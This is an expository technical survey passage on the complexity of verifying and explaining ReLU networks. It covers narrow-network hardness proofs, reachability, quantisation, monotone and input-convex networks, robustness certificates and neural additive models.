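The eight assignments to three variables become 21/64, 23/64, 29/64, 31/64, 53/64, 55/64, 61/64 and 63/64.

Binary digits would be simpler, but a ReLU network cannot reliably extract them from a real number. The first binary digit of x is 0 below 1/2 and 1 from 1/2 onwards, so a function that computes it must jump at 1/2, and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions. A network could replace the jump with a steep slope, but it would then output a fraction instead of a digit for every input on the slope.

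In the base-4 encoding, numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and numbers that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. No encoding lies between 1/2 and 3/4, so a continuous function has room to climb from 1 to 3 there:

```
lead(x)  = min(3, max(1, 8x − 3))
shift(x) = max(0, 4x − lead(x))
```

The first function reads the leading digit and the second removes it. For x = 29/64, the leading digit is 1 and the rest is 13/16. The next digit is 3, which leaves 1/4. The last digit is 1, which leaves 0.

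Two neurons per layer are enough to compute such functions, though the network becomes deeper. One neuron keeps a copy of x, while the other builds the result one operation at a time, using max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a) and min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b).

### Checking the formula with three neurons

The network must read the assignment again for every clause, so after reading each digit it moves that digit to the end of the number. With three variables, it does this by removing the digit from the front and adding the digit divided by 64. For example, removing the first digit of 29/64, which is 1, leaves 13/16, and adding 1/64 gives 53/64, which has the digits 3, 1, 1. After three steps, x is back at 29/64.

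A second number, p, records which clauses have failed. At the start of each clause, the network replaces p with 3/4 + p/4. This puts a 3 in front of the base-4 digits of p to mark the new clause as unsatisfied. When the network reads a variable that makes the clause true, it subtracts 3/4, which turns the 3 into a 0. It does this at most once per clause.

Take the formula (y1 or y2 or not y3) and (not y1 or y2 or not y3), with the assignment above:

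| Step | x | p |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 29/64 | 0 |
| Open clause 1 | 29/64 | 3/4 |
| Read y1, which satisfies the clause | 53/64 | 0 |
| Read y2 | 23/64 | 0 |
| Read y3 | 29/64 | 0 |
| Open clause 2 | 29/64 | 3/4 |
| Read y1, y2 and y3, none of which satisfies the clause | 29/64 | 3/4 |

The output is 3/4 because the second clause fails. If all three variables are true, x is 21/64, both clauses hold, and the output is 0.

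The conditional subtraction also has to be continuous. The network computes e/2 + p/16, where e is 1 if the variable satisfies the clause and 0 otherwise. Since p is always at most 1/4 or at least 3/4, the cases "variable does not help", "clause already satisfied" and "subtract now" fall into three separate intervals, so one continuous function of this number can handle each case correctly.

Each step changes either x or p. Two neurons compute the change and a third stores the other number, so the network has width 3. Its depth is proportional to m · n for n variables and m clauses. This proves NP-hardness when inputs are restricted to encodings. The problem is also in NP because the digits of a suitable input serve as a certificate.

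### The fractal gadget

If inputs can be any real number from 0 to 1, most of them don't encode a truth assignment. For example, 5/8 has the digits 2, 2, 0, and the function lead maps it to 2, which is halfway between true and false. The clause check might then output 0 even though the formula is unsatisfiable.

The network can't solve this by rounding each input to the nearest encoding, because a continuous function on an interval cannot jump from one encoding to another. But it can detect invalid inputs. Bournez and colleagues first define an ideal test:

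```
F(x) = 4x − 1   if 1/4 ≤ x < 1/2
F(x) = 4x − 3   if x ≥ 3/4
F(x) = 1        otherwise
```

This function removes a leading 1 or 3 and sends every other number to 1. Since F(1) = 1, a rejected input stays at 1. After n applications, the result is 0 exactly for the 2^n encodings. With three variables:

| Input | Digits | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29/64 | 1, 3, 1 | 13/16 | 1/4 | 0 |
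| 30/64 | 1, 3, 2 | 7/8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5/8 | 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each further application splits every zero into two. For example, 5/16 becomes 21/64 and 23/64. This self-similar pattern gives the gadget its name and explains how two neurons per layer can pick out exponentially many points. The network repeats the same small block n times.

The function F still jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, so the network replaces each jump with a steep slope of width ε just below that point. These slopes create some false zeros. On the slope below 1/4, the function takes every value between 0 and 1, including 5/16, which becomes 0 after two more steps. An input slightly below 1/4 therefore passes the three-step test.

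Every false zero lies within ε of an encoding with at most n digits, such as 1/4, whose digits are 1, 0, 0. Before checking the clauses, the network passes x through a filter that turns these trailing zeros into ones. It therefore treats inputs near 1/4 almost exactly like 1, 1, 1, the assignment that makes every variable true. If the formula is unsatisfiable, that assignment fails at least one clause, so the clause check rejects the false zero. If the formula is satisfiable, extra zeros don't change the answer, which is already yes.

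The final output is the number of failed clauses plus the result of the fractal test. It reaches 0 if the formula is satisfiable and is at least 1/2 everywhere otherwise. The network uses a fourth neuron to store the result of the fractal test while it checks the clauses. At width 3, no neuron is free to store this result, and nobody has found another way to do both checks.

The slopes must be extremely narrow, because the later layers magnify small differences. Bournez and colleagues set

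```
ε = 4^−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2)
```

For the formula above, with three variables and two clauses, this is about 2 × 10^−16. For ten variables and 40 clauses, it is about 10^−1,482, far below the smallest positive number that ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can represent. Writing it in binary takes about 4,900 digits, and the number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the formula.

### Counting, majorities and approximation

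The base-4 digits of p show which clauses an assignment leaves unsatisfied, so a network with three neurons per layer can also count these clauses. Its output for each encoded assignment is then this count, which makes several other questions hard too.

| Question | Complexity | Width 3, encoded inputs | Width 4, all inputs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does some input give output 0? | NP-complete | proved | proved |
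| Is every output above a given threshold? | coNP-complete | proved | proved |
| Is every output close to 0? | coNP-complete | proved | proved |
| What is the smallest output, roughly? | NP-hard | proved | proved |
| How many encodings give output 0? | #P-complete | proved | open |
| Do more than half of the encodings give output 0? | PP-complete | proved | open |

PP is the class of problems where the task is to decide whether more than half of the possible certificates are valid. For the last two rows, it is open whether a version for all real inputs is equally hard. The proof does not extend to that version because the filter can map several inputs to the same assignment, so the zeros no longer correspond one-to-one to solutions.

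The approximation result relies on Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3SAT formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. When the number of clauses m is large, it is therefore NP-hard to tell whether the smallest output is 0 or almost m/8.

Explanation queries are no easier. Suppose a width-4 network's decision is yes when the output described above is below 1/4 and no otherwise. The decision is then no for every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. By the earlier argument about the empty set, checking a sufficient reason is therefore coNP-hard even with a single feature.

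### Applying a narrow network repeatedly

Some systems apply the same network repeatedly. For example, a controller that steers a machine influences the state it receives as input at the next step. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study ReLU networks of width 4 that take four numbers between 0 and 1 and return four new ones. The reachability problem is to decide whether repeated application can lead from a given region of starting points to a given target region.

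They prove that such a network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and an unlimited tape of symbols, and at each step it reads and writes one symbol and moves one place along the tape. The network's four numbers have these roles:

- the first holds the tape to the left of the current position;
- the second holds the internal state and the rest of the tape;
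- the third is working space;
- the fourth is an error flag.

Moving along the tape transfers a digit from one number to another. Ignoring the internal state, suppose the left part is 1/4 (digit 1) and the right part is 13/16 (digits 3, 1). If the machine replaces the 3 with a 1 and moves right, the right part becomes 4 · 13/16 − 3 = 1/4 and the left part becomes (1/4 + 1)/4 = 5/16.

The fractal gadget checks a fixed number of digits in advance, but a Turing machine may run for any length of time. The error flag therefore checks the leading digits at every step, and once it rises, it never goes back down. If the left part starts at 1/3, all its digits are 1 and the flag never rises. If it starts at 1/8, its first digit is 0, so the flag immediately rises to 1/2. The target region requires the flag to be 0, so this starting point can never reach it.

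The difficulty of reachability depends on how many steps are allowed:

| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| T, written in unary | NP-complete |
| T, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| none | undecidable |

NEXP is like NP but allows exponential time and exponentially long certificates. Writing the bound in binary raises the complexity to NEXP because 50 binary digits can represent about 10^15 steps. NEXP is provably larger than NP, so the second problem has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP. The third has no algorithm at all, even with only one possible starting point, because an algorithm for it would solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. By contrast, with one neuron per layer and one input, deciding reachability within T steps takes polynomial time if T is written in unary.

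The simulation only works with exact arithmetic. Each move along the tape multiplies any error in one of the numbers by 4, so an error of 10^−16 grows to about 0.45 after 26 moves. Bournez and colleagues think reachability may be easier for networks that never increase the distance between two inputs, but have not proved it.

### Smooth activation functions

Many networks use smooth activation functions such as tanh, sigmoid or GELU instead of ReLU. Exact verification is even harder for these networks because it involves equations with exponentials, and whether any algorithm can solve such equations in general depends on unproven conjectures. Bournez and colleagues therefore study *robust* verification, which allows a tolerance δ. An algorithm must answer yes if some output comes within δ of the target region and no if every output is more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable.

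This problem is NP-complete at width 6 for tanh, sigmoid, GELU, Swish, ELU and many other activation functions. The proof replaces each step of the width-4 ReLU network with smooth neurons. Two approximate the ReLU function, and four copy the stored numbers using a tiny, almost straight part of the activation curve. With tanh, for example, tanh(0.01 · x)/0.01 is about 0.99997 when x = 1. The tolerance applies only to the output, so the numbers inside the network may still need very many digits.

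### Width times precision

Real computers store each number with a limited number of bits. Suppose every neuron's value has b bits and every hidden layer has W neurons. A layer then has at most 2^(bW) possible states. If each layer depends only on the one before it, we can verify the network as follows:

1. Find all the states that the permitted inputs can produce in the first hidden layer.
2. For each of these states, compute the state of the next layer, and list the results without duplicates.
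3. Repeat this for every layer, then check the outputs.

After the first step, a network with H hidden layers requires at most H · 2^(bW) layer evaluations. The running time grows linearly with depth, regardless of how many inputs lead to each state. If we also store how many inputs lead to each state, the same procedure answers the counting query.

| Neurons per layer | Bits per value | Possible states of a layer |
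|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | about 4.3 × 10^9 |
| 4 | 8 | about 4.3 × 10^9 |
| 4 | 16 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 4 | 32 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| 4,096 | 1 | about 10^1,233 |
| 4,096 | 8 | about 10^9,864 |

With four neurons per layer and 8 bits per neuron, a list with one bit per state takes up half a gigabyte. At a billion evaluations per second, 100 layers take about seven minutes. No computer could list the states of even one layer with 4,096 neurons.

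This resolves the apparent conflict with narrow BNNs, where b = 1 and only W matters. In the hardness proofs for ReLU networks, W is 3 or 4, but a single neuron must store n base-4 digits. That takes about 2n bits, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Limited precision also makes unbounded reachability decidable, because a system of four 8-bit numbers must repeat a state within about 4.3 billion steps.

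The first step of the procedure can be the hardest. With four 8-bit inputs, we can try all 2^32 combinations, but we can't try all 2^6,272 combinations of 784 8-bit pixels. We could instead read the pixels one by one and store only the running sum for each first-layer neuron, like the counters for BNNs. But these sums need more bits than the neurons' final values. With 8-bit weights and pixels, a sum of 784 products can take about 26 bits, so four neurons could have 2^104 combinations of sums, or about 2 × 10^31. If the inputs and first-layer weights are all +1 or −1, each sum has at most 785 possible values, so four neurons have at most about 4 × 10^11 combinations. A narrow low-precision network is therefore easy only if it has few inputs or its first-layer sums take few values.

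Low precision alone does not make verification easy for wide networks. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete when the precision is fixed but the width can grow. The problem is also NP-complete for exact numbers.

An earlier paper, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), proved that verifying networks with limited precision is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. The requirements in that proof are formulas about the individual bits of the output, and Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to this more expressive language rather than to the limited precision. They find that even with such formulas, the problem is only NP-complete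 if the precision is fixed in advance.

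## Does it help if the network is monotone or convex?

The restrictions so far limit a network's size or the numbers it uses. Monotonicity and convexity instead limit the shape of the function it computes, so they can help with networks of any width and depth. Checking a sufficient reason and finding a subset-minimal one are both easy in a monotone network. In a convex network with real inputs, both tasks are easy for one of the two decisions. Finding a minimum sufficient reason remains hard in both kinds of network.

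### Checking a reason with two evaluations

A classifier is monotone if raising a feature never lowers its decision. For any two inputs x and z, this means

```
if x_i ≤ z_i for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(z)
```

A monotone network can have more than two possible decisions, such as grades from F to A, as long as they have an order. If a feature counts against an applicant, like missed payments, we can reverse its scale. Any individual neuron is monotone in this sense, because we can reverse the scale of each input that has a negative weight.

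To check whether a set S is a sufficient reason, we keep the features in S fixed and evaluate the classifier twice, once with every free feature at its lowest value and once with every free feature at its highest. Because the classifier is monotone, the decision for any other setting of the free features lies between these two, so S is sufficient exactly when the two decisions agree. If the only decisions are approval and refusal, one evaluation is enough. For an approved applicant, we check only the lowest setting, because if that is approved, every other setting is too.

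*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) uses this to find a subset-minimal sufficient reason. Its algorithm drops features one at a time, as described in the first section, but replaces each verifier call with two evaluations of the network. It therefore uses 2d evaluations for d features, and it does not require the network's weights.

For example, suppose a lender rates each applicant's income, repayment history, savings and guarantor from 0 to 10, and approves the loan if the following score is at least 6:

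```
score = max(0.5·income + 0.3·history + 0.2·savings,  guarantor)
```

An applicant with the ratings (8, 10, 6, 7) gets a score of 8.2. If we try to drop the features from last to first, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Feature to drop | Lowest completion | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| guarantor | (8, 10, 6, 0) | 8.2 | drop |
| savings | (8, 10, 0, 0) | 7 | drop |
| history | (8, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | keep |
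| income | (0, 10, 0, 0) | 3 | keep |

The result is {income, history}. If the algorithm goes through the features in the opposite order, it drops the first three and returns {guarantor}, because a guarantor rated 7 is enough for approval.

A similar algorithm finds a subset-minimal contrastive explanation. It starts with all features free and goes through them one by one, fixing each feature only if the lowest and highest completions would still get different decisions. For this applicant, it returns either {income, guarantor} or {history, guarantor}.

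Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their program with Anchor, a popular tool that finds explanations by sampling. On a bankruptcy dataset, their program needed 24 classifier calls on average and Anchor needed 1,217. For 64% of the inputs, Anchor's explanation was not sufficient.

Two evaluations also answer a verification query if the region has a lowest and a highest point, as a box does. They do not help if the region has neither, as with "all images that differ from this one in at most six pixels".

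### Listing all the reasons

An applicant may want to see every subset-minimal reason, not just one. There can be exponentially many, so listing them all can take exponential time. Marques-Silva and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can even guarantee to find each new reason in polynomial time. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a decision of a monotone classifier with d features has more than d/2 subset-minimal reasons.

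The proof turns a formula made of clauses into a classifier with two features for each variable y, one for "y" and one for "not y". The classifier outputs 1 if both features of some variable are 1, or if every clause contains a literal whose feature is 1. On the all-ones input, the two features of each variable form a sufficient reason, so d features give d/2 such reasons. Any further reason contains at most one feature per variable and satisfies every clause, so it exists only if the formula is satisfiable. The formula (y1 or y2) and (not y1 or not y2) has two further reasons, {y1, not y2} and {not y1, y2}.

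In practice, a satisfiability solver can guide the search. The solver's formula has one variable per feature, which indicates whether that feature is fixed or free. Each round works as follows:

1. The solver proposes which features to fix.
2. Two evaluations of the classifier show whether these features are a sufficient reason.
3. If they are, the algorithm shrinks them to a subset-minimal reason and adds a clause that requires at least one of its features to be free from now on.
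4. If they are not, the algorithm shrinks the free features to a contrastive explanation and adds a clause that requires at least one of them to be fixed.

The search ends when no proposal satisfies all the clauses. The applicant above has two sufficient reasons and two contrastive explanations, so the solver runs five times. Each run could take exponential time, but the formulas are small because they describe only the explanations found so far, not the network. In Marques-Silva and colleagues' experiments, evaluating the classifiers took more than 99% of the running time.

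### The smallest reason is still hard to find

*Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks* (El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks, 2022) proves that finding a minimum sufficient reason and finding the minimum change are both NP-complete for monotone networks of threshold neurons. The proof reduces set cover to both problems. For vertex cover, a special case of set cover, the network has one input per vertex and one hidden neuron per edge. Each hidden neuron outputs 1 if the input for at least one end of its edge is 1, and the output neuron outputs 1 if all the hidden neurons do.

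On the all-ones input, the output is 1. A set of vertices is a sufficient reason exactly when the output stays 1 after we change all other vertices to 0, which means the set touches every edge. A minimum sufficient reason is therefore a smallest vertex cover. The minimum change for the all-zeros input has the same size.

A subset-minimal reason can be much larger than a minimum one. Suppose one central vertex is joined to 100 others. The central vertex alone is a sufficient reason, but if the deletion algorithm drops that vertex first, it returns the other 100.

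Monotonicity lowers the complexity of the minimum sufficient reason query from Σ2p to NP, because two evaluations of the network are enough to check a proposed set. Counting the inputs with output 1 remains hard, because a monotone network can be built from any graph so that these inputs are the graph's vertex covers, and counting vertex covers is #P-complete. Computing SHAP values is therefore #P-hard too.

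### Continuous activation functions do not remove the difficulty

El Harzli and colleagues attribute the hardness to the jump in the threshold function. They state that both queries take polynomial time under these conditions:

- all weights are non-negative;
- every feature has a lowest and a highest value;
- the activation functions never decrease, are continuous, and are differentiable almost everywhere, as ReLU is.

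The algorithm extends the sorting method for a single neuron to the whole network. For an input with output 1, it sets every feature to its lowest value and measures how much the score rises when each feature alone is restored to its actual value. It then fixes features at their actual values, largest gain first, until the output is 1.

However, these conditions are not enough. Consider a network with three inputs between 0 and 1 that outputs 1 if the following score is at least 1.5:

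```
score = x3 + 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
```

For the input (1,1,1), the set {x1, x2} is a sufficient reason, because the score is at least 2 whatever x3 is. But fixing x1 or x2 alone gains nothing, while fixing x3 alone gains 1. The algorithm therefore fixes x3 first, then has to fix both of the others, and returns all three features.

The mistake is in a lemma implying that the score's slopes in any two features have the same ratio at every input. This is true for a single neuron but can fail in a network, because hidden neurons can weight the features differently. In the example, the slope in x1 is 0 for some inputs and 2 for others, while the slope in x3 is always 1. Sorting by weight does work if all first-layer neurons weight the features in the same proportions, because the decision then depends on a single weighted sum.

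No other polynomial-time algorithm can work under these conditions either, unless P = NP. Given a graph, take the network

```
score = sum over edges {u, v} of  max(0, x_u + x_v − 1)
```

If we fix the vertices in S at 1 and set the others to 0, the score is the number of edges inside S. A set of k vertices contains at most k(k − 1)/2 edges, and it contains that many only if the vertices form a clique. With this number as the threshold, the all-ones input has a sufficient reason with k features exactly when the graph has a clique of k vertices. The same network shows that minimum change is NP-hard for the all-zeros input.

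The sets that the sorting algorithm returns are still sufficient reasons, though they may be larger than necessary. El Harzli and colleagues tested the algorithm on a network that predicts loan defaults from 28 features. The sufficient reasons averaged 27.6 features, so they barely narrowed down which features mattered. The contrastive explanations were much more informative, averaging 1.8 features.

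### Reasons that hold with high probability

The probabilistic reasons from the second section guarantee the decision only with probability at least δ, which can make a subset-minimal reason harder to find. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) shows that for decision trees, finding one takes polynomial time if δ = 1 but is NP-hard if δ can be any probability.

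The reason is that dropping features one at a time can get stuck. One of their examples is a classifier with three features that outputs 1 unless exactly two of them are 1. For the input (1,1,1), the probability of output 1 depends on the number of fixed features:

| Fixed features | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 5/8 |

For δ = 5/8, the empty set is good enough. But if we start with all three features, dropping any one of them lowers the probability to 1/2, so the algorithm stops immediately.

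This can't happen with a monotone classifier. If the decision is 1, fixing a feature at 1 never makes that decision less likely, and fixing a feature at 0 never makes it more likely. We can therefore start by dropping all the features with value 0. Dropping any other feature then never raises the probability, so one pass through the remaining features is enough. Arenas and colleagues conclude that finding a subset-minimal probabilistic reason takes polynomial time for every class of monotone Boolean classifiers whose counting query can be answered in polynomial time.

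These classes include monotone decision trees, single neurons with small integer weights, and narrow BNNs that compute a monotone function. They do not include wide monotone networks, for which counting is #P-complete.

The result may still be longer than necessary. For the four-feature scorecard in the second section and δ = 0.8, trying to drop each feature in turn, from first to last, leaves savings, missed payment and existing customer. A steady job alone would suffice, since it leads to approval with probability 7/8. Arenas and colleagues note that minimum reasons are hard to find even for monotone decision trees.

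Without monotonicity, subset-minimal probabilistic reasons can be hard to find even when the probabilities are easy to compute. Bassan and colleagues prove this for neural networks, using probabilities over a given list of data points. The problem can be hard even if the list has only one point. If the input is all ones and the data point is all zeros, taking fixed features from the input and free features from the data point can produce any Boolean input, so the search can encode a satisfiability problem.

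### Is a given network monotone?

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) notes that rules for credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support require monotone models. It proves that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone in a given feature is coNP-complete.

The proof turns a formula into a network g(z) that outputs 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable, and reaches 1 for some z otherwise. It then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and computes

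```
max(0, g(z) − t)
```

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is always 0 and therefore monotone. If g(z) = 1 for some z, raising t from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

A verifier can test monotonicity by running two copies of the network and searching for two inputs where the second is at least as high in every feature but gets a lower output. Wurm (2025) had already proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that checking more general rules, which can also refer to weighted sums of features such as income minus debt, is coNP-complete.

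Testing whether a network is monotone is easier when the network has few inputs or few neurons. A ReLU network is monotone in a feature exactly when its slope in that feature is non-negative in every linear region, so one can list the regions and check the slope in each.

For larger networks, developers usually build monotonicity in. The simplest way is to make all weights non-negative and use activation functions that never decrease. El Harzli and colleagues did this by setting every negative weight to 0 after each training step. Requiring non-negative weights rules out some monotone networks. For instance, if a is the weighted sum of income, history and savings, a ReLU network can compute the lender's score above as guarantor + max(0, a − guarantor), which is monotone despite the negative weight on guarantor.

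Another option is to enforce monotonicity when the network makes a prediction, as the tool COMET does, but this makes each evaluation slow. When Marques-Silva and colleagues explained COMET's predictions of cars' fuel consumption, each input took 106 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent evaluating the classifier.

### Networks that are monotone in only some features

A lender may want the score to rise with income but leave the effect of age unrestricted. Marques-Silva and colleagues conjecture that explanations are tractable only if the classifier is monotone in every feature. However, a few non-monotone features are manageable if they are Boolean. If m of the free features are non-monotone, we go through their 2^m combinations of values, and for each one we set the monotone free features to their lowest values and then to their highest. S is sufficient if the decision is the same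 every time.

Finding a subset-minimal reason then takes at most 2d · 2^m evaluations. With d = 30 features, of which m = 10 are not monotone, this is about 61,000. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in m.

If the exceptions are real-valued, checking S becomes a verification query with only m inputs, because the monotone features stay at their extreme values. With one hidden layer, we can answer this query by listing the regions. If the depth is unlimited, even one real-valued exception makes the problem hard, since verification is already hard with a single real input.

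### Convex networks: one guarantee is cheap

A ReLU network whose weights are all non-negative is both monotone and convex. Convexity means that the score at any point on the line segment between two inputs is at most the average of their scores, weighted by how close the point is to each input.

*Input-convex networks* are convex but need not be monotone. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) defines them with non-negative weights on hidden neurons' outputs and weights of any sign on the inputs, which may feed directly into later layers as well as the first. The score is convex because a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying ReLU to a convex function keeps it convex.

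The loan network from the first section is input-convex, since its score is h1 + h2 + h3 − 1. The lender required approval whenever x1 ≥ 1/2, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0. To check this for real inputs, we can find the lowest score with one linear programme:

```
minimise     h1 + h2 + h3 − 1
subject to   h1 ≥ 0,   h1 ≥ x1 + x2 − 1
             h2 ≥ 0,   h2 ≥ 1 − x1 − x2
             h3 ≥ 0,   h3 ≥ x3
             1/2 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,   x2 = 1,   x3 = 0
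```

The constraints allow h1 to be larger than the first neuron's actual output, but minimising the score pushes it down to the correct value. If h1 had a negative weight, minimising would push it up instead. The minimum is −1/2, so the requirement fails, as we found earlier by checking the activation patterns. In this case, one linear programme is enough for any number of neurons and layers, and the region can be any that linear inequalities describe.

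Finding the highest score is hard. Take the graph network from the second section, which adds up the distances between the two inputs of each edge, with every edge weight equal to 1 and every input between 0 and 1. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, where the score is the number of edges between the vertices set to 1 and those set to 0. The highest score is therefore the largest number of edges that any division of the vertices can cut, which is NP-hard to compute. A guarantee over a box of real inputs thus has a very different cost for each decision:

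| Guarantee | Monotone network | Input-convex network |
|---|---|---|
| Every input gets output 1 | one evaluation | one linear programme |
| Every input gets output 0 | one evaluation | coNP-complete |

The same applies to explanations. If the decision is 1, checking a sufficient reason takes one linear programme, and finding a subset-minimal one takes d linear programmes. If the decision is 0, checking a sufficient reason may require trying all 2^m corners, where m is the number of free features.

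Convexity is much less useful for Boolean inputs, because the linear programme may return fractions. The subset-sum network in the second section uses the distance between a weighted sum and a target, which is convex, so even finding the lowest score is NP-hard with Boolean inputs and two hidden neurons. Minimum sufficient reasons remain hard to find for real inputs, because the clique network above, whose weights are all non-negative, is both monotone and convex.

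Like monotonicity, convexity is easier to build into a network than to test for. The test takes polynomial time for one hidden layer but is hard for two. For one layer, Froese and colleagues group the neurons that switch at the same hyperplane and check whether each group as a whole bends the function upwards. For example, 2·max(0, −x) − max(0, x) is convex despite its negative weight, because the slope rises from −2 to −1 at x = 0.

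### Certificates from a single slope

A guarantee for one decision can be enough when attackers want to change only that decision. In spam filtering, for example, attackers only try to make spam look harmless. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore give the positive score to the class whose detection needs protection, such as spam or malware.

Their certificate uses the fact that a convex function never falls below its tangent plane. Let g be the score and s its vector of slopes at the input x. If the input changes by δ, then

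```
g(x + δ)  ≥  g(x) + s · δ
```

The score therefore stays positive as long as the change is smaller than g(x) divided by the size of s. How we measure the size of s depends on how we measure the change:

| Size of the change | Size of s | Guaranteed radius for the loan applicant (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| sum of all changes (L1) | largest slope | 1 |
| Euclidean length (L2) | Euclidean length | about 0.58 |
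| largest single change (L∞) | sum of all slopes | 1/3 |

The calculation uses the absolute values of the slopes. For this applicant, the score and all three slopes are 1. The L∞ radius of 1/3 is exact here, since lowering every feature by 1/3 reduces the score to 0. In general, the true radius may be larger than the calculated one.

Computing the certificate takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. In Pfrommer and colleagues' experiments, this took 2 to 3 milliseconds per input, while α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, took 6 to 9 seconds to check a single radius. One experiment represented malware files as images with one pixel per byte, scaled to values between 0 and 1. An L1 radius of r then means that no change to r or fewer bytes can stop the network from classifying the file as malware.

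With a convex network alone, the unprotected class must form a convex region, so any mixture of two harmless files also counts as harmless. To relax this, Pfrommer and colleagues sometimes transform the input before it enters the network, for example by adding each pixel's distance from the average as an extra feature. The transformation shrinks the guaranteed radius by at most a known factor. In this example, the factor is 2 for L1 changes and 1 for L∞ changes, so the L∞ radius doesn't shrink.

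### Lipschitz constants of convex networks

A Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee for both decisions, because it limits how fast the score can rise as well as fall. Froese and colleagues show that for input-convex networks, computing the constant takes polynomial time in the L1 norm. In the L∞ norm, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the number of inputs d. In the Euclidean norm, it is W[1]-hard.

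The L1 constant is the steepest slope in any single feature. As with Euclidean length, we can remove the biases without changing the constant, because a convex function is steepest infinitely far along a line, where the biases no longer matter. We then evaluate the network at 1 and −1 for each feature, with all other features at 0. The largest of these 2d outputs is the L1 constant. For the loan network, removing the biases leaves

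```
max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, −x1 − x2) + max(0, x3)
```

Setting one feature to 1 or −1 gives an output of at most 1, so the L1 constant is 1. For example, the input (1/2, 1/2, 0) has a score of −1 and is refused, and changes that add up to less than 1 cannot turn the refusal into an approval. This guarantee took only six evaluations, although an exact check of the same decision is hard.

For L∞, all features can change at once, so we must evaluate the network without biases at all 2^d combinations of 1 and −1. The largest output for the loan network is 3, at (1,1,1). This search is NP-hard when d is unlimited, because the largest output of the graph network above over these combinations is twice the largest number of edges that a division can cut.

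## Does it help if the features interact little?

Minimum sufficient reasons are still hard to find in monotone and convex networks because the benefit of fixing one feature can depend on which others are fixed. If the features don't interact, a modest number of verifier calls is enough to find one. The problem becomes hard again once features interact in pairs, unless the interactions follow a simple pattern.

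### One subnetwork per feature

In a neural additive model (NAM), as mentioned earlier, each feature has its own subnetwork:

```
score = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fd(xd)
```

The model outputs 1 if the score is at least 0. Each subnetwork computes a curve that may rise and fall, so the model need not be monotone. Users normally interpret the model by plotting these curves.

Suppose a lender uses four features, each scaled to run from 0 to 10, and b = −2. The subnetwork for age computes

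```
f(x) = −2 + max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 5)
```

which rises from −2 at x = 0 to 3 at x = 5, then falls back to −2 at x = 10. An applicant whose scaled age is 3 gets 1 point from it. The table lists the points from all four subnetworks:

| Feature | Applicant's points | Lowest possible points | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| debt | 1 | −5 | 6 |
| income | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| age | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| savings | 2 | 1 | 1 |

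The score is 6, so the lender approves the loan. A feature's loss is the most the score can fall when only that feature is free to vary. Because the subnetworks share no inputs, all free features can take their worst values at once, and their losses add up. A set S is therefore a sufficient reason exactly when the losses of the features outside S total at most 6.

To find a minimum reason, we first free the features that can change the score least, as with a single neuron. Freeing savings and age can change the score by 4 points. Freeing income as well would allow a change of 8, so the minimum reason is {debt, income}. If we freed debt first, we would have to keep the other three features.

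Debt is part of the reason even though it gives the applicant only 1 point. A plot of the points each feature contributes would therefore not show the minimum reason.

### How many verifier calls this takes

Only the column of lowest points is hard to compute. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, fill it in with a verifier:

1. For each subnetwork, start with a lower and an upper bound on its lowest output.
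2. Ask the verifier whether the output always stays above the midpoint, and keep the half of the interval that still contains the lowest output.
3. Repeat this for all subnetworks in parallel until the intervals for the losses no longer overlap, which fixes their order.
4. Use a binary search over the sorted list to find how many features to keep, with one verifier call on the whole model per step.

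If the initial interval is 10 points wide and the closest losses differ by 0.01, the second step takes about ten rounds. With 24 features, the binary search then takes about five more calls. Trying every subset of the features would instead take about 17 million calls. If two losses are equal, their intervals never separate, but the second step still ends because the lowest output of a ReLU subnetwork is a fraction with a limited number of digits. The number of rounds is at most proportional to the length of the model's description.

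Bassan and colleagues compared their method with two greedy methods that drop one feature at a time, either in a fixed order or starting with the features that affect the output least. The greedy methods guarantee only subset-minimal reasons. In these experiments, the free features could move only within a small distance of their actual values. The table gives the average number of features in a reason and the average time:

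| Dataset | Sorting by loss | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
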